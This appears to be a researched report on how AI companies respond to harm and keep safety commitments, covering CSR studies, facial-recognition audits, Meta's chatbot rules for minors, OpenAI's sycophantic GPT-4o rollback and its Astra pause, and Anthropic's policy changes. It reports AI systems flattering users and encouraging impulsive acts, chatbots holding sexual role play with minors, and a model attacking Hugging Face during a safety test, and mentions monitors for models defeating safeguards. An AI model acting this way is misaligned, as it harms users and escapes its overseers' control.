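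Charles Kang, Frank Germann and Rajdeep Grewal (2016), in *Washing Away Your Sins?*, compared four explanations using data on more than 4,500 firms over up to 19 years. Besides insurance, penance and good management, they considered whether companies give more when they have money to spare. Their statistical model, a structural panel vector autoregression, estimates how changes in any one of CSR, irresponsible conduct and financial performance are related to later changes in the other two. If firms use CSR as penance, for instance, CSR should tend to increase after irresponsible conduct.

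The results supported the good management and penance explanations, but not insurance or spare money. Companies that did CSR as a matter of course tended to benefit financially, while those that used it to make up for past misconduct did not undo the financial damage. Gilroy (2016), in *Corporate social responsibility*, an article from Germann's university, summarizes that CSR is good for the bottom line but "doesn't wash away a firm's sins".

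Walker, Zhang and Yu (2016), in *The angel-halo effect*, came to a different conclusion. They examined changes in responsible and irresponsible conduct, separately and together, and found that CSR may counteract the financial costs of irresponsibility. In their view, firms can "get away" with some misconduct if they also do CSR. Whether CSR works as insurance is therefore unsettled. An executive who believes Walker and colleagues has a much stronger financial reason to fund good works before a risky launch than one who believes Kang and colleagues.

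Both studies measure how CSR affects a company's finances, and neither shows whether it makes the company's products safer or more dangerous. Even the support for good management means only that responsible companies did well financially, so a large grants programme is not evidence of careful product testing.

Research on moral licence comes closer to that question, because it measures conduct. In *License to Ill* (2013), Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong studied 49 Fortune 500 companies. Those that had done more CSR tended to behave more irresponsibly afterwards, and the link was stronger where the chief executive made a greater public display of being moral. This fits the idea that leaders feel they have earned some credit by doing good, but the sample is small and the study can't rule out other causes. For example, a company expanding fast may give more to charity and also make more mistakes.

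In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, a 2017 working paper, John List and Fatemeh Momeni describe an experiment in which they hired more than 3,000 workers for a real job and introduced CSR for some of them. About 20% more workers acted against the firm's interests when CSR was part of the job. Further variations of the experiment suggested that the reason was moral licence, in which doing good makes people feel freer to behave badly.

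These studies are good evidence that CSR can make some people behave worse, but only weak evidence that it affects AI executives this way. The workers were cheating an employer they had only a brief connection with, whereas an executive who launches an unsafe product harms users and may help the employer. The studies don't justify assuming that a particular AI company became careless because it gave money away.

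### Criticism of "AI for good"

Rosa Fioravante's *Beyond the Business Case for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examines strategic CSR, social responsibility that a company chooses partly because it helps the business. Fioravante accepts that the business argument can persuade companies to behave responsibly, but argues that it is limited because it focuses on obeying the law and protecting the company's reputation. A company that cares only about these may settle for "digital washing", or looking responsible about digital technology without being so. Fioravante therefore wants companies to have moral reasons as well as commercial ones.

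This helps to explain why a company might prefer a grant to a change in its product. If both would improve its reputation equally, a company with purely commercial motives has reason to choose whichever is cheaper and less disruptive, which will often be the grant. A company acting for moral reasons would ask which one the affected users need. But Fioravante is arguing about what companies ought to do, and doesn't measure how many engage in digital washing.

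Hatami, Hermes and Firoozi (2023), in *Moral laxity*, use the term "pseudo-CSR" for social responsibility policies that employees and managers only pretend to carry out. They blame individuals for this more than business strategy, and argue that organisations can prevent it by helping people discuss and think through moral problems. Their paper is conceptual, so it doesn't test whether this works. The research on ethics staff suggests that a launch date can still take priority over the concerns of people with strong moral views.

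Hatami and colleagues define true CSR as fully carrying out the policies in a company's CSR report. This definition can miss harm from an AI company's products. A company that promised 100 grants and paid for them all would meet it even if it released a dangerous chatbot in the same week. Hatami and colleagues also say that a company can't be called responsible if it harms society while reporting good deeds, but that is a judgement about the whole company, and checking the CSR report would not reveal the harm.

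The computer scientist Ben Green makes a more basic criticism in *"Good" isn't good enough* (2019). He argues that people working on AI for social good rarely define "good" and tend to rely on vague ideas that they expect everyone to share. They also look for small improvements that technology can make, without asking what social change these lead to in the long run. For example, an AI tool might help people fill in a complicated benefits application when a simpler form would help more of them. The tool is still useful to someone who needs the money this month, so the criticism is a reason to consider alternatives before paying for the tool, not to dismiss such projects altogether.

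### Separating the grant from the product decision

Suppose a company is about to launch a chatbot that will have 5 million conversations a month about medicines. In tests, it recommends a dangerous dose in one conversation out of 10,000, which would be 500 times a month. The engineers can prevent 400 of these, but the fix will take two months. The company has given a medical charity enough money to treat 20,000 extra patients this year. The table shows the 12 months after the planned launch date.

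| Decision | Dangerous answers | Extra patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on time and never fix the fault | 6,000 | 20,000 |
| Launch on time and fix it after two months | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Wait two months and launch with the fix | 1,000 | 20,000 |

The charity treats the same number of patients whatever the company decides, so the grant is no reason to choose one launch plan over another. The company may have other good reasons. Waiting would mean losing 10 million conversations, many of which would have helped somebody. An executive could reasonably weigh that loss against the extra 1,000 dangerous answers that come from launching on time and fixing the fault later. Never fixing the fault would be much harder to defend.

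The grant would matter to the decision if it competed with the fix for the same money, or if it paid for research that helped the engineers finish sooner. Otherwise the company should judge the grant and the fix separately. Adding them together would also hide that the patients who benefit from the grant are probably not the users who receive the dangerous advice.

None of this makes the grant less valuable. A treatment for Alzheimer's disease would be worth having even if OpenAI had paid for the research purely to impress regulators, and Google's flood forecasts are useful to people who never use its chatbot. Such a project becomes a substitute for responsibility only when a company uses it to answer questions about its products, for instance by responding to a complaint about dangerous doses with the number of patients its charity has treated. In its reported response to the eight states'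 lawsuits, OpenAI mainly defended ChatGPT's safeguards, which at least addressed the product itself, whether or not the safeguards turn out to be good enough.

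## Emergency interventions after public harm

Unlike a charitable grant, an emergency fix changes a product, sometimes within hours, and protects the people who would otherwise have used the harmful version.

Most emergency interventions follow a similar course. A journalist, a researcher or a crowd of users exposes a product flaw that the staff may or may not have known about. Executives who would never have read an internal report on it now want it gone within days, so a team blocks some words, switches off a feature or restores an older version. Once public attention moves on, the company either changes how it builds and approves products or goes back to working as before.

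### What a crisis does to the power of ethics staff

Ethics staff usually have little control over whether a product team fixes a problem. Ahlawat and colleagues found that in a crisis, companies asked ethics staff to act fast and let them do whatever they thought necessary. One of the 26 interviewees said they could "be more heavy-handed in how we fix the model".

Ethics staff normally lack evidence that harm to the public also damages the company, but in a crisis they can point to the damage the scandal is already doing. One participant said that reducing harm does not get priority "until executives truly see the damage".

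Staff sometimes gain extra influence before anything has gone wrong. An engineer working on information reliability said that product teams cooperated more readily during elections and public unrest, when the company could see the risk coming. The engineer developed a way to distinguish types of sensitive content during those periods, and it grew into a broader project on such content. Ahlawat and colleagues conclude that the extra power is temporary but the changes staff make with it can last. They don't estimate how often this happens.

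Some ethics teams deliberately prioritize crises because a good response shows executives why the company needs an ethics team. This is a sensible way for a small team to win resources. But a team that prevents a scandal has little visible evidence of its success, so executives may reward crisis response more than prevention.

### Quick fixes made without ethics staff

Product teams may choose a shallower fix if they handle a crisis alone. One participant, describing an emergency response to bad publicity, had the impression that product teams would choose "band-aid" solutions "9 times out of 10" when responsible AI staff were not involved. Such a fix reduces the harm users see without changing the data or the system that causes it.

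Before public demonstrations of important new products, one company introduced a blocklist of content its systems must not produce. The blocklist broke other systems at the company, which suggests that nobody had tested it properly. In other cases, ethics staff later had to repair or rebuild fixes that product teams had designed without them.

A crude fix can still be the right first step. Blocking a harmful answer protects users immediately, while collecting better data and retraining a model may take months. But it also hides the underlying problem, which removes much of the pressure to fund the slower repair.

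### How four companies answered criticism of facial recognition

Facial recognition software identifies people by comparing images of their faces with a database. By 2018 several large companies were facing similar complaints about its bias, its effect on privacy and its use by the police. Wen and Holweg (2023), in *A phenomenological perspective on AI ethical failures*, compared the responses of Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Google, using 166 media reports and 48 company documents. They identified four types of response, listed here from the most defensive to the most accommodating:

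- **Deflection:** Amazon blamed the people using its software, Rekognition. When the American Civil Liberties Union found that Rekognition had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with criminals, and academics found that it was biased, Amazon argued that the technology depended on how customers used it and that the academics had tested it improperly.
- **Improvement:** IBM accepted that its software made too many errors on darker-skinned women, retrained it, and released a million varied photographs of faces to help other developers. It had taken the photographs from the website Flickr without asking the users, so its attempt to make the software fairer caused a privacy scandal.
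- **Validation:** Microsoft asked governments to regulate the technology and brought in outsiders to check its conduct. It hired a former US attorney general to examine AnyVision, an Israeli company in which it had invested. The audit found no mass surveillance programme in the West Bank, but Microsoft sold its stake anyway.
- **Pre-emption:** Google announced in December 2018 that it would not sell general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked through the policy questions. In 2020 it supported a proposed five-year European ban.

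These labels describe each company's public position better than how much it gave up. Google mostly offered face detection, which finds a face in a picture without identifying the person, so it had less to lose than Amazon. Google was also partly reacting to events. Earlier in 2018, thousands of its employees had signed a petition against its work on military drone footage, and Google had then published its AI principles and let the contract lapse.

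Wen and Holweg suggest, as ideas for further research, that a company's response may depend on how much money the technology brings in, how important it is to the company's strategy, and whether it conflicts with the company's stated values. Rekognition earned about $3 million in 2018, roughly 0.01% of Amazon's cloud revenue, so money is a weak explanation for Amazon's response unless the company expected that revenue to grow.

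They also examined share prices and the tone of news coverage in the four weeks before and after the criticism. Both moved briefly, but neither showed a significant lasting change. An executive could conclude that a scandal will pass whether or not the company thoroughly fixes the problem. However, four companies are too few to detect a modest effect, and investors had little reason to care about a product that earned Amazon so little.

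During the June 2020 protests over the killing of George Floyd, four technology companies' policies on facial recognition became more alike. IBM left the market. Amazon stopped police from using Rekognition for a year and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a federal law regulated it, and Google reaffirmed that it did not sell it for surveillance. Amazon had heard most of the objections by 2019, when its board advised shareholders to reject a ban on sales to governments, so the protests seem to have changed its position more than any new information about the software did.

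### What changed after the Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades*, a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, exposed IBM's errors. It tested whether commercial software could correctly identify members of parliament as male or female from photographs, which the researchers chose to include enough women and darker-skinned people. In May 2017 they tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. They sent the results to the companies that December and publicly named the companies in February 2018.

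For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the overall error rate and the gap between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (audited) | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ (audited) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
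| IBM (audited) | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos (not audited in 2017) | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon (not audited in 2017) | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 points |

All three audited companies released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so making the software fairer did not require making it less accurate overall. In August 2018, software from Amazon and Kairos, which were not among the three companies, still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women respectively, but made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

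This is unusually good evidence that products changed, because the researchers tested the software instead of relying on the companies' announcements. It is weaker evidence that public exposure caused the whole change. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their software might also have improved over the same period. When *Gender Shades* came out, IBM's chief architect for Watson said the company had been working on a better model for eight or nine months. If so, IBM began the work before it received the results, although publicity may have made it finish sooner.

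Being named alongside competitors may also have helped. Microsoft and Face++ released their new versions one day apart, which would make sense if no company wanted to be the last to fix the problem, but could also be a coincidence.

IBM's figures show why someone outside the company should test a repair. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a similar test, but it counted only results to which its software gave a confidence score of at least 99%. When Raji and Buolamwini counted every result in which the software detected a face, the error rate was 17%, almost five times as high.

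The improvement was also narrow. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Even perfect accuracy would not settle whether police should use the technology to watch a crowd. IBM and Microsoft had largely treated the audit as an engineering problem, but the decisions of June 2020 were about who should be able to buy the technology.

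### OpenAI withdraws an overly agreeable model

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's own testers had doubts about the update, which was meant to make the chatbot's personality more intuitive and effective. Instead, the chatbot became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also encouraged anger and impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for someone having a mental health crisis. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

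The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). OpenAI had trained the model partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes it more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like being agreed with, so this score could favour flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, had together weakened the main score that kept sycophancy in check.

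OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly" off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for the model discouraged it, but the release process did not test for it.

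OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable figures and the testers' unease. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The flaw was partly foreseeable, because the testers had noticed something important, though they had not identified it. OpenAI had no rule requiring it to investigate their concern before launch.

OpenAI repaired the model quickly. It started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, complaints and other evidence had convinced the company that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. This was easier than repairing a flaw present from the start, because OpenAI had a working older version to restore.

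OpenAI also announced changes to its release rules. The safety tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. It had used tests for made-up answers and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. It now promised to treat those problems, and problems with reliability or personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the user figures looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models earlier, and publish the known limitations of smaller updates.

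These are the right kinds of changes because they address the decision to release the flawed update as well as the update itself. They still depend on someone at OpenAI being willing to delay a popular model because a few testers feel uneasy. OpenAI wrote its account a week after the launch, when it could only describe its plans.

OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, in a short statement that did not mention the testers' doubts. Within a few days, it published a longer statement admitting that it had launched despite a warning. The admission is credible partly because it was embarrassing. Flattery has since become one of the complaints in Arizona's lawsuit against OpenAI.

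### Meta changes its chatbot rules for minors

Meta's problems with romantic chatbots lasted much longer, and its safety staff had objected before journalists did. The company released AI companions, chatbots with different personalities, in early 2024. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters report published by DZRH News, describes internal messages from that period, which became public on 26 January 2026 in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general.

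In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic AI companions portrayed as under 18, writing that he did not think this was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the company's head of global safety, agreed that staff should push to prevent it. Nick Clegg, then its head of global policy, asked whether Meta really wanted to be known for sexual companions for teenagers and predicted an "inevitable" backlash.

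In March 2024 a Meta employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard" for controls to let parents turn the chatbots off. According to the employee, the company's generative AI leaders refused, saying that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had made the decision.

The evidence about Zuckerberg is second-hand, because the filing contains no messages that he wrote. It is also mixed. One employee reported that he wanted to block sexually explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from having romances with underage characters. According to a summary of a meeting that February, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed". Meta says that New Mexico chose the documents selectively and that they show Zuckerberg asking for protections.

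In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots included sexualised underage characters and took part in sexual role play with users of all ages. On 14 August Reuters reported that Meta's written rules had allowed the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, which ran to more than 200 pages, according to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the Reuters story as carried by Global News.

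Meta's chief ethicist took part in approving rules that the company later disowned, so consulting ethics staff may not lead a company to better fixes. A review can fail because the reviewer approves something harmful, as well as because managers ignore the reviewer.

Meta removed the passages on romantic conversations with children from its chatbot rules after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the passages errors that contradicted company policy, and admitted enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised some other passages Reuters raised, and it declined to share the updated rules. Senator Edward J. Markey's office complained in a letter to Meta that the company changed the rules only because Reuters exposed them. Markey had first written to Zuckerberg about the chatbots in September 2023.

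Meta then updated its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance, The Decoder reported. In October 2025 it announced that, from early 2026, parents would be able to turn off teenagers' private chats with AI characters, block individual characters and see some information about the subjects their children discussed. Parents would not be able to turn off Meta's general AI assistant, according to Fortune (2025). The announcement came 19 months after the message about the rejected parental controls.

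Meta went further on 23 January 2026, when it announced in an update to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) that over the coming weeks it would stop teenagers worldwide from using its AI characters until a new version was ready. Oreskovic (2026) notes that Meta announced this quietly, adding it to an old blog post days before a trial in New Mexico. The timing suggests that the trial influenced the decision, but Meta said it wanted to focus on building a better version.

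In July 2026 Meta said it would alert parents if a teenager's conversations with its AI suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, describes another addition from October, which lets parents see the topics their children ask about in the app but not the conversations.

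Meta therefore did more than delete a few sentences. Pausing access to the characters was a bigger product change than anything the safety staff are known to have won in 2024. But the company made it almost two years later, after two press investigations and with a trial approaching, and teenagers could use the companions in the meantime. It is also unclear whether child safety staff now have more power to stop a launch, since parental controls reduce the risk in an existing product but do not determine who will approve the next one.

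### When a fast fix is enough

An emergency intervention is a legitimate response to a harm that the company could not reasonably have foreseen. Some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed thought it impossible to fix every problem in a new technology before release, and wanted to see how people would use it. OpenAI concluded that its tests would never catch everything. A model may behave well in thousands of tests and then fail when millions of people use it for purposes nobody had considered. A responsible company therefore watches for problems after release, admits them quickly and can reverse the release.

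This argument is much weaker if staff already knew about the flaw. Even then, their knowledge doesn't prove negligence, because every large product has known faults and a company has to fix the worst first. A vague feeling that a chatbot's tone is wrong is easier to misjudge than a written warning from the head of child safety policy. The severity of the harm and the cost of preventing it matter too. It may be reasonable to launch a chatbot that occasionally gives awkward answers, but a company needs a very good reason to leave out a control that would protect children.

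Repeated emergencies can also mean that a company is relying on quick fixes instead of improving how it develops products, especially if the same kind of failure returns after the company said it had fixed it. For example, if a company blocks one chatbot's sexual answers to children but its next chatbot also gives them, it has probably repaired the first product without changing how it tests products. The number of incidents alone is misleading, because a company with 100 products will probably have more incidents than an equally careful company with one.

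A more direct check is whether the new release rules would have stopped the old launch. OpenAI's might have, because a reviewer could now cite the testers' unease as a reason to block the update, but someone could still have decided that the favourable user figures mattered more. Outsiders can't run the same check on Meta without seeing its revised rules and knowing who has to approve them.

A company can make a lasting change without new release rules. Permanently withdrawing a product, as IBM did with facial recognition, prevents further harm from new sales. A small accident with an obvious cause may need only a small repair, and adding a review after every mistake would eventually slow down useful products without making them much safer.

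Public attention usually fades before anyone can tell whether a company has kept its new rules. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that New Mexico had asked for a court-appointed child safety monitor, paid for by Meta, to oversee the company's compliance for at least five years. The monitor could investigate internal systems, receive confidential reports from employees and publish findings. Meta called the state's focus on one company misguided, because teenagers use hundreds of other apps, and said the measures would infringe on parents' rights and free expression.

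## Which commitments held when they became costly

Companies often make promises when those promises are easy to keep, such as after a scandal, when a promise hurts the company less than continued criticism would. Outsiders can better judge how committed a company is later, if keeping the promise would mean losing a contract or falling behind a rival.

### Why cost matters as evidence

Keeping a promise is not evidence of a company's principles if the promise forbids only what the company did not want to do. A maker of translation software that vows never to build armed drones will almost certainly keep its word, but so would a competitor with no principles.

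Suppose, for illustration, that half of all AI companies are serious about their promises and outsiders can't tell which. If keeping a promise requires no sacrifice, every company keeps it, so a company that keeps it still has a 50% chance of being serious. Now suppose keeping the promise means giving up a large contract, which 80% of the serious companies would do but only 20% of the others. A company that gives up the contract then has an 80% chance of being serious, and one that takes it has a 20% chance.

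The cost of keeping a commitment is hard to measure. A company that turns down a customer may win others who admire the refusal, so the relevant figure is the net loss, which outsiders can only estimate. A high cost also doesn't show that a promise was wise, because a company could sacrifice a great deal for a rule that protects nobody.

### Google's pledge on weapons

In June 2018, after its employees petitioned over military drone footage, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as well as surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that the company would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue, and that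 the list might evolve.

The pledge may have cost Google business in October 2018, when the company decided not to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles, but it also said that parts of the contract fell outside its government certifications, so it might have lost the bid anyway. In December 2022, with the pledge still in force, it won a place on the replacement contract, worth up to $9 billion across four companies. The pledge therefore left Google free to do a lot of military business.

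Google removed the list in February 2025. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote in a company blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to build AI that supports national security, among other aims. Google replaced the list with a promise of human oversight and due diligence, in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

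That July, Google was one of four companies to receive Pentagon AI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It is unclear whether the old pledge would have ruled out this work, because much military AI has nothing to do with weapons. With the pledge removed, an employee who objects to a weapons project can no longer cite a company rule against it and has to argue about what counts as appropriate oversight. The removal does not show that Google has built a weapon.

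### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Compute, or computing power, is one of the scarcest resources at an AI company, and chips that a safety team is using can't be used to train or run products.

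OpenAI's promise was more specific than most, but smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a fifth of the computing capacity the company had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023. If that capacity later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the total.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team, that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that it never came close to receiving the share it had been promised. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever and resigned that month, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team.

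OpenAI did not announce that it was dropping the promise. In a letter to US senators that summer, it said it had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety over several years, and that this had always covered safety work across the whole company. The 2023 announcement had assigned the computing power to superintelligence alignment, a much narrower subject. If "safety" includes routine filtering of harmful answers, a company could reach 20% without using any of that computing power for the research it originally promised.

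This case is harder to judge than Google's because the evidence of a breach comes from a press report and a departing employee. OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing how much computing power the team asked for and how much it received. Without those figures, outsiders can't check even the broader version of the promise.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out safety levels with stricter security and testing for more dangerous models. Anthropic said the policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not put the necessary protections in place in time. The promise applied regardless of what other companies did, which is why it would have been so hard to keep.

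For more than two years Anthropic never had to pause, but the policy did have some smaller effects. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Those protections took work and blocked some legitimate questions.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the unilateral commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It added that it was hard to tell when a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had become less interested in regulation, and that no company could meet the highest security requirements alone.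 Instead, it promised to publish a list of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

The revised policy still provides for delay, but according to Time magazine, only if Anthropic considers itself the leader in the AI race and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant. This is a much weaker promise than the original, because a company can't easily prove that it is in the lead and Anthropic would judge both conditions itself.

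A pause would have put a lot of money at risk. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue, its recent revenue projected over a full year, had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. A short pause would not have eliminated that revenue, but customers could have moved to a rival whose models kept improving.

On 18 November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. By 24 November the Center had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, so they probably did not all sign for the same reason.

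Anthropic's argument from February is the obvious defence against the second charge. If a pause by one company would only give the lead to a less careful one, keeping the promise would hurt the people it was meant to protect. This might be true, but the argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep selling its models, and every competitor could use it too. The criticism is strongest when it says that readers of the 2023 policy could not have relied on its promise when it mattered most.

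### Anthropic's refusal of two military uses

In the same week it gave up the pause commitment, Anthropic kept a different restriction at considerable cost. It had received one of the four Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million, and its terms barred the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

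Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. He wrote that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current AI models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. Claude was already helping the military with intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, and Amodei wanted that work to continue.

The next day President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government normally uses that label for firms connected with foreign adversaries. The label can require military contractors to stop using a company's products in their defence work, so Anthropic stood to lose more than one contract. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

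Anthropic sued in March, arguing among other things that the government was punishing it for its views. Company executives told the court that the government's actions could reduce Anthropic's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

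This is the clearest example of a company keeping a restriction when it became costly. Anthropic knew about the threatened penalties before it refused, and a competitor was ready to take the work. The refusal did have commercial benefits. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend, though few executives would accept a fight with the federal government to sell more subscriptions. Backing down might also have driven away employees who had joined because of the company's values.

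The two decisions, made within days of each other, show that the same company can keep one commitment and drop another. The military restriction named two uses, and Anthropic could comply by refusing to sell. The pause would have stopped it from developing its main product for an unknown length of time. A company may be willing to lose even a very large customer, but not its place among the leading developers.

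### Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material

The Chinese company Moonshot gave up some of a model's ability to limit misuse. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

Moonshot had a good reason to make the change during training. On 4 November it published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download the weights and run the model without the company's filters, and Moonshot can't take back the copies. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model is one of the few precautions that still work after the release, although a skilled user could try to train it back in.

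The sacrifice was real but probably modest. Security teams use the same skills to find weaknesses in their own systems, so some customers would have preferred the higher score. The model still did far better than its predecessor, which scored 33%, so the release gave the public a much more capable hacking tool. Unlike the Anthropic cases, this one doesn't test an earlier promise, but the mitigation did make the product worse on a measure that buyers notice, which a purely symbolic policy would not have done.

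### OpenAI's training pause

If a model in development reaches Critical, the highest danger level in OpenAI's safety framework, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development", even if it has no plans to release the model. For cyberattacks, a model reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

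On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached this level. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. A month earlier, one of its other models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during what was supposed to be a safety test.

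OpenAI confirmed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers studied smaller runs. Many other research tasks also remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

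OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total for the cost. Automated systems now monitor models for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards, and OpenAI estimates that they use about 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitor. Staff are expected to stop any activity flagged as a likely violation of a critical security boundary unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

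OpenAI was also under financial pressure when it delayed the research. Yicai reports that its revenue rose 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and that some investors were disappointed. The delay is therefore some evidence that OpenAI's executives cared about the safeguards.

But the delay was limited. Altman said that he still expected to release new models soon and that the slowdown would affect later ones. Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. That was within five weeks of the announcement that Astra might be at the Critical level. The framework permits such a launch if OpenAI judges the safeguards to be good enough.

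Critics quoted by Yicai pointed out that outsiders can't check whether OpenAI finished the security work. Some suspected the slowdown was marketing, or worried that AI companies would start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly. OpenAI also faced political pressure. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* connects the slowdown with Senator Bernie Sanders's threat of action in the Senate.

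It is also unclear whether OpenAI was mainly keeping a promise or responding to an emergency. The Critical rule covered Astra, but Astra had not attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework. On 29 September The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the attack. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* adds that company emails seen by the newspaper showed executives calling for faster testing. If the report is right, OpenAI accepted a delay because of a public incident, after staff warnings had failed to persuade it.

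OpenAI still deserves some credit for the pause as a commitment kept at a cost, because it had published the Critical rule before the incident and acted on it before it was certain that Astra met the definition. The pause is weaker evidence than Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, where the government's orders and the court records confirm what Anthropic lost by refusing.

### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

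A few famous cases can't show how often companies keep their promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined a larger set of cases in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to accept eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments covered testing by internal and external red teams, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding people who report faults, labelling AI-generated content, publishing reports on models, researching risks to society, and using AI to address major social problems.

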